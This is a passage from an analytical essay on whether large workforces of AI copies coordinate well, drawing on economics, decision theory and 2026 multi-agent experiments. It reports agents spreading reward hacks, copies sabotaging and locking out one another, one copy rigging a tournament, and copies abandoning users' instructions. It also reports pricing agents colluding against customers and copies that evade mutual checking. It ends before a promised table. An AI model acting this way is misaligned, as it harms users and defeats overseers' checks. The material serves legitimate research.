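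Shulman had anticipated part of this. A company that improves an emulation must stop others from copying it without permission. He expects this to be hard to do with patents and copyright, because labour is a much larger share of business costs than any software is today, so the temptation to steal emulations would be greater. A superorganism could instead refrain from making too many copies of itself. Shulman's war example is also hard for Hanson to answer with contracts, since no contract compensates someone who dies in the retaliation.

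Trade also has costs. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) lists bargaining, enforcing contracts, and deals that fail because one side knows something the other doesn't. Companies can avoid some of these costs by merging, but then have more trouble getting managers to act in the owners' interests. Dai suggested that AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do, because they could create a new AI to serve both sets of aims. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he concludes that AIs that can merge this way would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same laws that protect people's property. That would undermine Hanson's hope that humans could live safely under a legal system they shared with machines.

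If Hanson is right about contracts, even selfish copies could achieve most of the gains from working together, so they might not be slow at all. Ten thousand copies that trade with one another might produce as much as ten thousand loyal ones, but control of the results would be divided, because each copy would own part of the proceeds and could refuse to join a plan it disliked. For a fast take-off by a single AI system, this divided control may matter more than a modest loss of output.

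### Knowledge on the spot

Hayek's argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) could apply even to loyal copies, because it doesn't depend on conflicting interests. He contrasts scientific knowledge, which a committee of experts might collect, with knowledge of passing circumstances. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. Head office can ask for statistics, but statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences. Hayek thought most economic problems came from change, so even an accurate report might arrive too late. He concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

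Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this case by turning more local knowledge into data that a firm can copy and send, and by allowing head office to process more of it. They cite an estimate that people can consciously reason through as little as 60 bits of information a second, whereas the AI models of 2025 could take in hundreds to a couple of thousand pages at once. Some firms began to centralise with much simpler tools. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each shop would stock.

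Their model compares two arrangements. Local managers can own their shops, which gives them a stronger reason to learn about their customers, or head office can own everything and direct the shops together. There are N shops, and head office can process information from K of them. Joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, while α is the share of that value a manager would still produce without head office. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to do better when

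λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 shops and α at 0.2, if head office can process information from only ten shops, central ownership is guaranteed to be better when joint direction multiplies the value of effort by more than 12. This threshold falls to 2.4 if head office can process information from 50 shops, and to 1.2 if it can process information from all 100. The condition is sufficient, so central ownership may also be better below these thresholds. When local knowledge cannot be transferred at all, the model gives Hayek's result that managers should own their shops.

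Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite rising concentration in American business, such as the four largest firms' share of retail, which rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. That fits their argument, but large firms also gain from cheaper purchasing and well-known brands, and the trend began long before today's AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that even an economy run entirely by AI might leave some decisions to local systems, because signals take time to travel, which matters in fast trading and on Mars, and because the machines themselves create new situations that no plan has covered. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy if communication and processing become much faster.

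That expectation is more likely to hold when an AI head office supervises human managers than when it supervises its own copies, because copies work and write as fast as the head office reads. An AI that can take in a million tokens at once has room for 1,000 tokens from each of 1,000 copies, but only 100 tokens, or about 75 words, from each of 10,000. In the model's terms, N has grown while K may have stayed the same. The head office could use more copies to read and summarise the reports, but that would bring back layers of management, and some detail would be lost at each one.

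Loyal copies can get around this limit because the copy on the spot shares head office's goals. Head office can therefore delegate decisions to it without paying for the audits and bonuses that human firms need to stop employees from misusing their authority. Hayek's argument then shows that central control has limits, but not that a workforce of copies is as limited as a human one.

A copy making a local decision still needs to know how that decision affects everyone else. In markets, prices supply much of this information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without having to learn why. Hayek thought that even a single mind that knew all the facts would need a similar number for each scarce resource, summing up its importance, because it couldn't reconsider the whole plan at every small change. Copies could use such numbers to share computing time, and would have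 no reason to exaggerate their needs. But a copy couldn't learn from a higher price for computing time that another copy had just changed the format of the file it was about to read.

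## The view that copies are more fragile because they err together

On this view, the similarity that helps copies of an AI trust one another also makes them fragile, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If one copy misreads a specification, the others probably will too. A company that hires 10,000 people gets a range of educations, habits and blind spots, so when one engineer misreads the specification, a colleague who reads it differently may notice.

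Most of the evidence comes from experiments, published in 2026, on how groups of AI agents fail. Some of the researchers propose remedies, and none conclude that the failures they found limit AI growth.

### Counting independent judgements

Suppose n advisers each estimate a quantity and a manager averages their answers. If their errors are unrelated, some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The variance of the average error, a standard measure of its spread, is then 1/n of the variance for one adviser. If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, less of the error cancels. The sum of the errors then includes n terms for the advisers' own variances and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs, each r times as large. The variance of the average works out at (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of one adviser's, so the n advisers are worth

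n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. With r at 0.1, 1,000 copies are worth 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Making more copies hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation r | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
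|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If people's errors had a correlation of 0.01, eleven people would be worth as much as the 1,000 copies with r at 0.1.

The measured correlations between copies are much higher than 0.1. Fortuna and Bertalanič put 529 questions that can only be answered by rough estimation to 15 open-weight models and collected 2.5 million answers. The errors in two answers from the same model typically had a correlation of about 0.91, so 30 copies are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent, whereas independent answers with no shared bias would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent. The copies had not influenced one another, but each model had a typical error on each question and mostly repeated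 it when asked again. When the copies debated for three rounds, their answers moved 93 per cent closer together, but the shared error hardly changed.

The largest of those models had 72 billion parameters, and all of them were poor at the task. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested stronger models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Each copy read a record of the opening rounds and worked out which of two hinting conventions each player was using. For players who had received a hint, a single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 per cent of the time and a single copy of Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11 per cent of the time. Three copies were all wrong 16 per cent of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 9 per cent for Opus 5.5. If the errors had been independent, those figures would have been 3.4 and 0.15 per cent. The stronger model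 made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them were made by all three copies. Using a different formula, based on how often all the copies fail at once, the paper finds that three copies of GPT-5.4-mini are worth 1.64 independent observers and three copies of Opus 5.5 are worth 1.11.

People also err together. Beaumaster and Schrater examined a forecasting tournament and found that three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95 per cent of questions. If their errors were independent, the figure would again be 0.15 per cent, so the copies of Opus 5.5 failed together about three times as often as forecasters of about the same individual accuracy. By the same formula, the three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and the copies all read the same record, while forecasters could consult different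 sources. In another dataset, three people labelling photographs were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

Shared errors can also make a manager too confident. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had agents report on documents and found a correlation of about 0.72 between their reading errors. When software combined the reports as if they were independent, its estimated range contained the true answer 94 per cent of the time with one report but only 26 per cent with 32 reports on the same evidence, because the extra reports narrowed the range without adding much information.

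### Work that needs independent judgement

The effective number measures how much information copies add, not how much work they do. If 1,000 copies each convert one file a day by a known procedure, they convert 1,000 files a day whatever the value of r. The copies' similarity mainly changes when failures occur. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of getting its file wrong. If errors are independent, about ten files go wrong on a typical day. If the copies always err together, all 1,000 files go wrong on about one day in 100, and none go wrong on the other days. The average is ten bad files a day in both cases.

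Shared errors can even help with some jobs. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two judgements that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If the job needs both to be right, it fails 36 per cent of the time with independent errors but only 20 per cent with identical ones. Identical errors are worse if one judgement backs up the other, because the job then fails only when both are wrong, which happens 20 per cent of the time with identical errors and 4 per cent with independent ones.

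Similarity between copies therefore does most harm when an organisation relies on second opinions, for example to decide whether a design is safe or a proof is correct. It also hurts searches, because copies that choose where to look may all choose the same place. A manager can assign each copy a different place, but the copies may still overlook the same things. A research project includes both work that mostly follows a procedure, such as running a planned experiment, and work that takes judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run.

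### Copies that make the same choice

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from the risk-testing team at the AI developer Anthropic, gives several examples of agents making the same choices. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the team asked a swarm to build impressive things, more than half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws pictures by following rays of light, or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

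Anthropic's job-queue experiment had a worse result than duplicate branch names, which are easy to fix. The agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Asking often helps one agent when the others ask rarely, but it is useless when every agent does it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players can gain by betraying others but do better if everyone cooperates, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. Agents in a pricing experiment also quickly settled on the same prices.

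Anthropic expects many agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. That is plausible, but its report gives no results from people doing the same tasks. People can also act alike, as when a crowd trying to buy concert tickets overwhelms a website. The job-queue agents also had no way to agree on whose turn it was, which most workforces have. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could settle such rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

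### Trusting too much and too little

Copies also need to know when to believe one another. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and because the scouts' reports partly overlapped, its false reports would eventually contradict an honest one. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the rate of lying rose, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. The scouts were scripted programs, so the experiment measures how gullible a single agent is. That gullibility matters for a workforce of copies because a false report that deceives one of them would probably deceive many.

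The opposite mistake is to ignore a colleague who is right. Psychologists study it with hidden-profile tasks, which divide the facts among a group so that no member can find the right answer alone. Suppose four people must choose between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three good things about Ann, and each knows a different good thing about Ben. Each person knows three points for Ann and one for Ben, but together they know three for Ann and four for Ben.

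*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains why researchers also give these tasks to one agent that has all the facts. If that agent succeeds, the group's failure must come from the discussion, not from weak reasoning.

Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, with 400 trials for each model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance, because the facts that every agent knew favoured the wrong option.

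Human groups fail in the same way. *Consilience* (2026) cites experiments going back to 1985 and a 2012 meta-analysis that found groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone already knew and were less likely to find the right answer when the facts were scattered. The scattered-facts results therefore show that most copies share a human weakness, not that theirs is worse. Copies may also have an easier way around it, because they can send every fact to one copy and let it decide, as long as the facts fit in its context.

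### Mistakes that spread

Copies can also pick up mistakes from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

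Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94 per cent of agents who had seen the automatic check accept a teammate's cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced these first cheats to a sentence in their shared instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

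Vaid then put one cheating agent into each of several networks of 256, in which every agent could see the work of six neighbours. No label marked the cheating as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. In networks where the honest agents gave no warnings, 30 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds. But none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

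Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Similarity between copies can therefore protect a workforce as well as endanger it, because a developer that trains one model to resist a temptation gives every copy the same resistance. But no single test can establish that a model has this resistance. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

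Vaid partly explains the spread of cheating by comparing the agents to people, who are more likely to break a rule when they see others break it and get away with it. The accepted cheat also showed the agents a method that worked. Neither explanation applies only to copies, and Vaid did not test people on the same problems.

AI agents can have a strong tendency to agree even when nothing is at stake. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each agent one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no leader and no instruction to agree.

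For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here m is the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. If 55 agents in 100 support an option, m is 0.1. With β at 3.75, the next agent chooses that option 68 per cent of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With β at 0.5, the agent chooses it about 52 per cent of the time, and the group keeps wavering.

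To agree completely within a reasonable time, a group needs β to exceed about half the natural logarithm of its size. That threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β also falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a largest group size at which its agents can agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000, the largest size in the study. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to models struggling to detect small majorities in large groups. If that is right, showing each agent a running count might raise the limit.

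De Marzo and colleagues compare these numbers with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group. On that comparison, copies coordinate better than people, and a swarm could settle on a file format or a naming rule without a manager. But the agents did no work together. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results show that "a basic ingredient is in place", not that the agents can cooperate on complex tasks.

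The same pull is dangerous when one option is wrong, because a small early lead for the wrong answer can grow until the whole group holds it. If 1,000 copies vote after watching one another, a unanimous result may contain little more information than the first few votes. Testing a small group may not reveal the problem. According to City St George's, the university of one researcher on a related 2026 study, the size at which a group's behaviour changes depends on the model and on what the group is deciding.

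### Adding variety

One reply is that copies do not have to stay so alike. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and many will run on different models. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that, with small models, two agents that differed in model, instructions or tools could match or beat 16 identical ones.

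Mixing models has limits too. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams of identical copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 between the errors of 15 current models on two sets of questions. The effective-number formula implies that even an unlimited number of models with such correlations would be worth only two or three independent ones. Chen also shows that the average correlation can be a poor guide to how often all the models fail at once. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on 5.2 per cent of the mathematics problems, about two and a half times the share predicted by a standard calculation from the correlations.

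An AI that uses other models instead of copies of itself also can't assume that they share its goals, because their weights differ. It therefore loses the advantage on which Shulman's and Dai's arguments depend. Varying the copies' contexts would avoid this problem, but may do less to reduce shared errors. Beaumaster and Schrater gave half the copies in each team a differently labelled version of the hinting conventions. This broke one shared habit, but the teams still did worse than they would have with independent errors. Letting Opus 5.5 think for 13 times as long did not help either, and three copies were still worth only 1.10 observers.

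When Bara's reports came from 16 separate sources instead of one, the overconfidence disappeared. A workforce of copies can therefore learn more by investigating different things than by all rereading the same file. Dividing the investigation helps less when the copies already have all the evidence and are misinterpreting it.

### Building institutions

Anthropic attributes the failures of trust to agents' lack of the institutions people use to decide whom to believe. Agents, in its words, have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Making agents more suspicious would help them catch the lying scout, but would also make them more likely to dismiss the one colleague with the decisive fact. People manage the same trade-off through institutions. People who lie risk their reputations, courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and peer review gives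 a dissenter a hearing. These arrangements change what people gain by telling the truth, but don't make anyone a better judge of it.

Language models' training data includes a great deal about all these institutions. Anthropic found that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have motives and that a consensus can be wrong, but the models did not reliably act on this unless prompted. Anthropic does not consider these failures permanent, and it calls for training environments that put social pressure on agents and for new systems designed for workers that can copy themselves.

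Vaid's results suggest that such systems would need early warnings about cheating. With one cheater in a team and no label on its work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the automatic check had accepted the cheat: 82 per cent of agents then cheated despite a warning. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team first. Objections alone may not be enough. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a quarter of a group of 100 Google DeepMind agents raised the alarm about a cheat, but according to Vaid they had no tools to stop it.

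Copies may be able to staff these institutions themselves. In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer read each piece of work before it entered the record. The reviewer was a copy of the same model as the workers, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Giving a copy a different role, with no change to its weights, was enough for it to catch cheating that other copies were willing to do. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers who read them cheated anyway. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting the rejected work would stop the spread.

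## Whether copies share goals

In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer rejected the workers' cheats even though it had the same weights and differed only in its instructions, so identical weights don't guarantee that copies will pursue the same goal. Shulman's loyal copies and Dai's giant companies both require a shared goal, so much of the case for copying depends on when copies would share one.

### Goals about the world and goals about oneself

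If two copies both want a company's server to run well, each gets what it wants when the other repairs a fault. If there is only enough computing power to run one copy, both want it to go to whichever looks after the server better. But if each copy wants its own task to succeed, or wants to survive, its goal refers to itself, so each wants the computing power for itself.

The conflict disappears if a copy takes "I" to mean its weight file. All the copies then share the goal "I survive", because the file survives as long as someone keeps it. But without special training, the models that Hao and Ho questioned almost never regarded an identical deployment as themselves.

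Training can also give every copy the goal of finishing whatever task it receives. The copies share this goal because it comes from their weights, but each copy's task comes from its context. Ten thousand copies may therefore pursue 10,000 different results, some of them incompatible.

Some AI safety researchers expect similar AI systems to coordinate easily because they may share nearly all their weights. One objection is that this argument would also apply to people, whose brains are much alike but who still fight wars and miss bargains that would benefit both sides. The reply is that people don't have the same aims. Two brothers may have the same upbringing and both want the family house, but each wants it for himself. Human conflict is therefore evidence that a similar design does not prevent conflict, but it is weaker evidence about minds that want the same state of the world.

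Copies of an AI system may not share goals, even if they have no selfish aims. An assistant that serves its user faithfully takes on that user's interests. If two customers want the last seat on a flight, their assistants will compete for it, even if both assistants are copies of one model.

### The prisoner's dilemma between exact copies

Two copies with selfish goals might still cooperate, depending on how they reason about each other. The example in *Can you control the past*, an essay on decision theory, is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and doesn't care about its copies. The authorities copy it perfectly and move the copy a long way off. Suppose each then chooses once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect, and receives these payoffs:

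| This copy's choice | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The copies face a dilemma only because each wants the money for itself. If both cared about their combined winnings, each should cooperate whatever the other does, since two cooperators win 6 between them, a cooperator and a defector win 5, and two defectors win 2.

Causal decision theory recommends the action that would cause the best result. Neither copy can influence the other. Defecting brings a copy 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so a causal reasoner defects. Its copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

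The philosopher David Lewis accepted this conclusion, arguing in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that defecting is rational "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". He agreed that people who cooperate with a like-minded partner will probably end up richer. But each would have been richer still by defecting, because the partner's choice did not depend on theirs.

Lewis's title refers to a puzzle in which a player can take a visible $1,000. The player also receives $1 million if a predictor expects them to leave the $1,000. He pointed out that the best way to predict someone's choice is to put a replica of that person in the same situation and watch. Each prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma acts as an imperfect replica of the other, and a copy of an AI would be a much better replica.

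Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Let p be the chance that the other copy makes the same choice as this one, whichever choice that is. Cooperating brings 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3p. Defecting brings 1 with probability p and 5 otherwise, for an average of p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when

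3p > 5 − 4p, that is, when p > 5/7.

Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma that pays each of them 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A copy that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's should cooperate if the chance that they choose alike is above about 71 per cent. At 80 per cent, cooperating brings 2.4 on average and defecting 1.8, while at 60 per cent cooperating brings 1.8 and defecting 2.6. Deterministic copies with identical inputs always choose alike, so each compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. The threshold varies with the payoffs. In Lewis's version, defecting gains a player $1,000 and the partner's cooperation is worth $1 million, so the threshold is only 50.05 per cent, and even a stranger might be similar enough to exceed it.

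Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had not followed his own points to their conclusion. Someone with an exact double can ensure what the double does, without causing it in the ordinary sense. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and considered it as effective as real causation.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued for cooperation on different grounds, which he called superrationality. If reason alone dictates an answer, all rational players will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and because each player prefers the first outcome, they all cooperate. The argument requires every player to be rational, to expect the others to be rational, to expect them to expect it, and so on.

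Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends in 1983. Each friend made one choice, which applied against all nineteen others, with the table's payoffs paid in dollars. Each would have received $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. Several defectors had considered that the others might think as they did, but still treated their own choices as independent. Copies of an AI would have much better reason to expect each other to choose the same way.

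Even superrational players can fail to cooperate when a small doubt spreads. In a variant that Hofstadter credits to Bob Wolf, twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but a single push leaves those who refrained with nothing. A player who wavers slightly will realise that the others are probably wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. If each of the others has an independent chance of more than about 11 per cent of pushing, pushing pays better on average. With 10,000 players, that threshold falls to about 0.02 per cent. Copies would be safer than people to the extent that they waver together, because then either everyone pushes or nobody does.

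Identical reasoning also doesn't help when exactly one player should act. Hofstadter imagines a trillionaire who offers twenty people a $1 billion prize, paid only if exactly one of them sends a telegram. Players who all reach the same answer either all send one or all stay silent. If each instead rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only on one particular number, the chance that exactly one telegram arrives is about 38 per cent. Copies that can talk to each other could agree on who sends it.

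Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). It treats a choice as the output of a decision function, a procedure that turns a situation into an action and may run in several places at once. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sums up the theory's advice as choosing how you would like "all instances of your decision function to behave". Two copies running the same function therefore cooperate. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* points out that they don't need identical minds, as long as they share the part that makes the decision.

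*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that a functional reasoner defects against a player whose decision comes from an unrelated function, such as a causal reasoner. When the two players' functions are only similar, a functional reasoner can take into account the chance that they give the same answer, as an evidential reasoner does. But functional decision theory counts only correlations that come from shared reasoning, while evidential decision theory counts any correlation that makes the player's own choice evidence of the other's.

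One difficulty with functional decision theory, noted in the 2023 paper, is that it needs something like a formal theory of logical causality to work out what else would be different if a fixed calculation gave another answer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also calls its recommendations "insane" for several problems, including the dilemma with a twin.

### When copies know different things

Exact copies are rare in practice. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that two AI agents would need the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions to be exact copies. Copies that have worked separately for a day don't meet the last condition, because their contexts differ.

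Suppose one copy has read an email suggesting that the other plans to defect. Its choice now depends partly on the email, which the other copy hasn't seen, so it can no longer assume that they will choose alike. If the other copy still follows the same reasoning with probability q and otherwise defects, cooperating brings 3q on average and defecting brings 1, so cooperating is better when q exceeds 1/3. The threshold was 5/7 when a copy that failed to match always did the opposite. The likeness needed to make cooperation worthwhile therefore depends on what the other copy would do if it stopped matching.

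Even if copies have usually made the same choice in the past, their choices may not depend on each other. Two players who each cooperate nine times in ten for unrelated reasons will make the same choice 82 per cent of the time. Each has a 90 per cent chance of facing a cooperator whatever it does, so it would average 2.7 by cooperating and 4.6 by defecting. A copy would need to know that the same considerations will decide both choices, which is harder to establish once the copies have read different things. Copies could avoid some of this difficulty by agreeing on a rule before they branch, if they would still follow it after learning that they would gain by breaking it.

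The argument also weakens as the group grows. Kundu and colleagues calculate how much imperfect similarity could cost if each of n players assumes that any other player will follow its change of strategy with probability b. Once nobody wants to change, a player may fall short of the best result that a common strategy could bring by up to

R(1 − b^(n−1)),

where R is the difference between its highest and lowest possible payoffs. With b at 0.99, the shortfall is at most 1 per cent of R for two players but could reach 63 per cent for 100. This is a worst case. In two of the dilemmas they tested, including the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation is the only stable outcome once b exceeds one half, and in a third the threshold is two thirds.

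Kundu and colleagues also tested whether language models reason in these ways. They gave nine models a one-off prisoner's dilemma, with a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar the other player was to the model, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. Six of the nine defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100. These six had switched completely to cooperation by a score somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4-mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of its decisions at a score of 80, its highest rate, but never cooperated at higher scores.

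The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own winnings. As the scores rose, more of it resembled Hofstadter's argument, but concern for the players' total welfare stayed rare. The models that cooperated therefore seem to have done so because they expected to gain. They cooperated much less in games with more than two players.

Some models were also too easy to persuade. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses, which carry no information about how anyone will play. A dishonest agent could exploit this by presenting a false score. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reach the same conclusion, rather than on whether the two were the same model. They also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable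 models favoured evidential reasoning more. If that trend continues, future copies with selfish goals may cooperate more readily than today's.

### Copies with incompatible tasks

In a 2026 study of multi-agent systems, Anthropic put copies of the same model in direct conflict. Three copies, each on its own virtual machine, had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine. Each copy's instructions specified a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each of several Claude models.

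Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They cut off each other's access, repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and disguised their own to avoid detection. Many runs ended when one copy locked the others out, and other runs ended when all but one copy gave up.

In 98 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, all three copies agreed to a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the copies worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. The 98 per cent figure covers only how runs ended. In some runs, one copy first won by force and then gave up its advantage. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative, and that they can take forceful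 action sooner.

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 copies settled which language to use by holding a tournament to find which one made the program run best. The copy assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. Rust won, and the losing copies accepted the result, although this meant abandoning their users' instructions.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* explains why this kind of agreement can be hard to reach. Two parties may both prefer any deal to a fight but favour different deals, and choosing a rule to decide between them restarts the dispute, because each rule favours someone. High intelligence doesn't remove the problem. But according to the essay, bargaining is likely to fail mostly between systems that different developers trained separately, which may have different ideas of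 fairness. Even two runs of the same training procedure can produce incompatible ideas of fairness, because they start from different random numbers. Copies of one set of weights avoid that difficulty, which may have helped the Mythos 5 copies agree on a tournament even though each wanted a different winner.

In Anthropic's other games, copies with separate interests ended up at both extremes. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents that betrayed one another all at once could communicate, and the betrayal sharply reduced everyone's rewards. Hofstadter's argument requires players to choose alike and to realise that they will. These agents chose alike, but they all chose betrayal, which left them worse off than if they had all cooperated.

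In the pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product. They had the same wholesale cost and the same instructions to maximise their own profits. In standard theory, each seller has reason to undercut the others slightly and take all the customers, which drives the price down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

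The same model family can betray its copies in one game and collude with them in another. One possible reason for the collusion is that sellers who can see every price notice undercutting at once and can respond in the next round. The sellers also cooperate at their customers' expense. An overseer who gives copies competing goals so that they will check one another can't assume that they will keep competing.

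### Agents that serve different users

Most agents that meet in ordinary work will have less sharply opposed tasks. For example, several people's agents can use the DoorDash command-line tool to add food to one group order, as Paliskara and colleagues note in their November 2026 summary of research on such cases. The full study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), tested five models in 77 scenarios in which users' requests compete for something they share. It compared one agent serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

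In one environment, agents acting for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four agents had to get corrections into a shared program before a release deadline. A third involved urgent patients and a clinic with a full calendar, and a fourth involved group orders and bookings. The table shows how teams of two Claude models did in the first three environments when agents could send messages. Scores are percentages of the best possible outcome.

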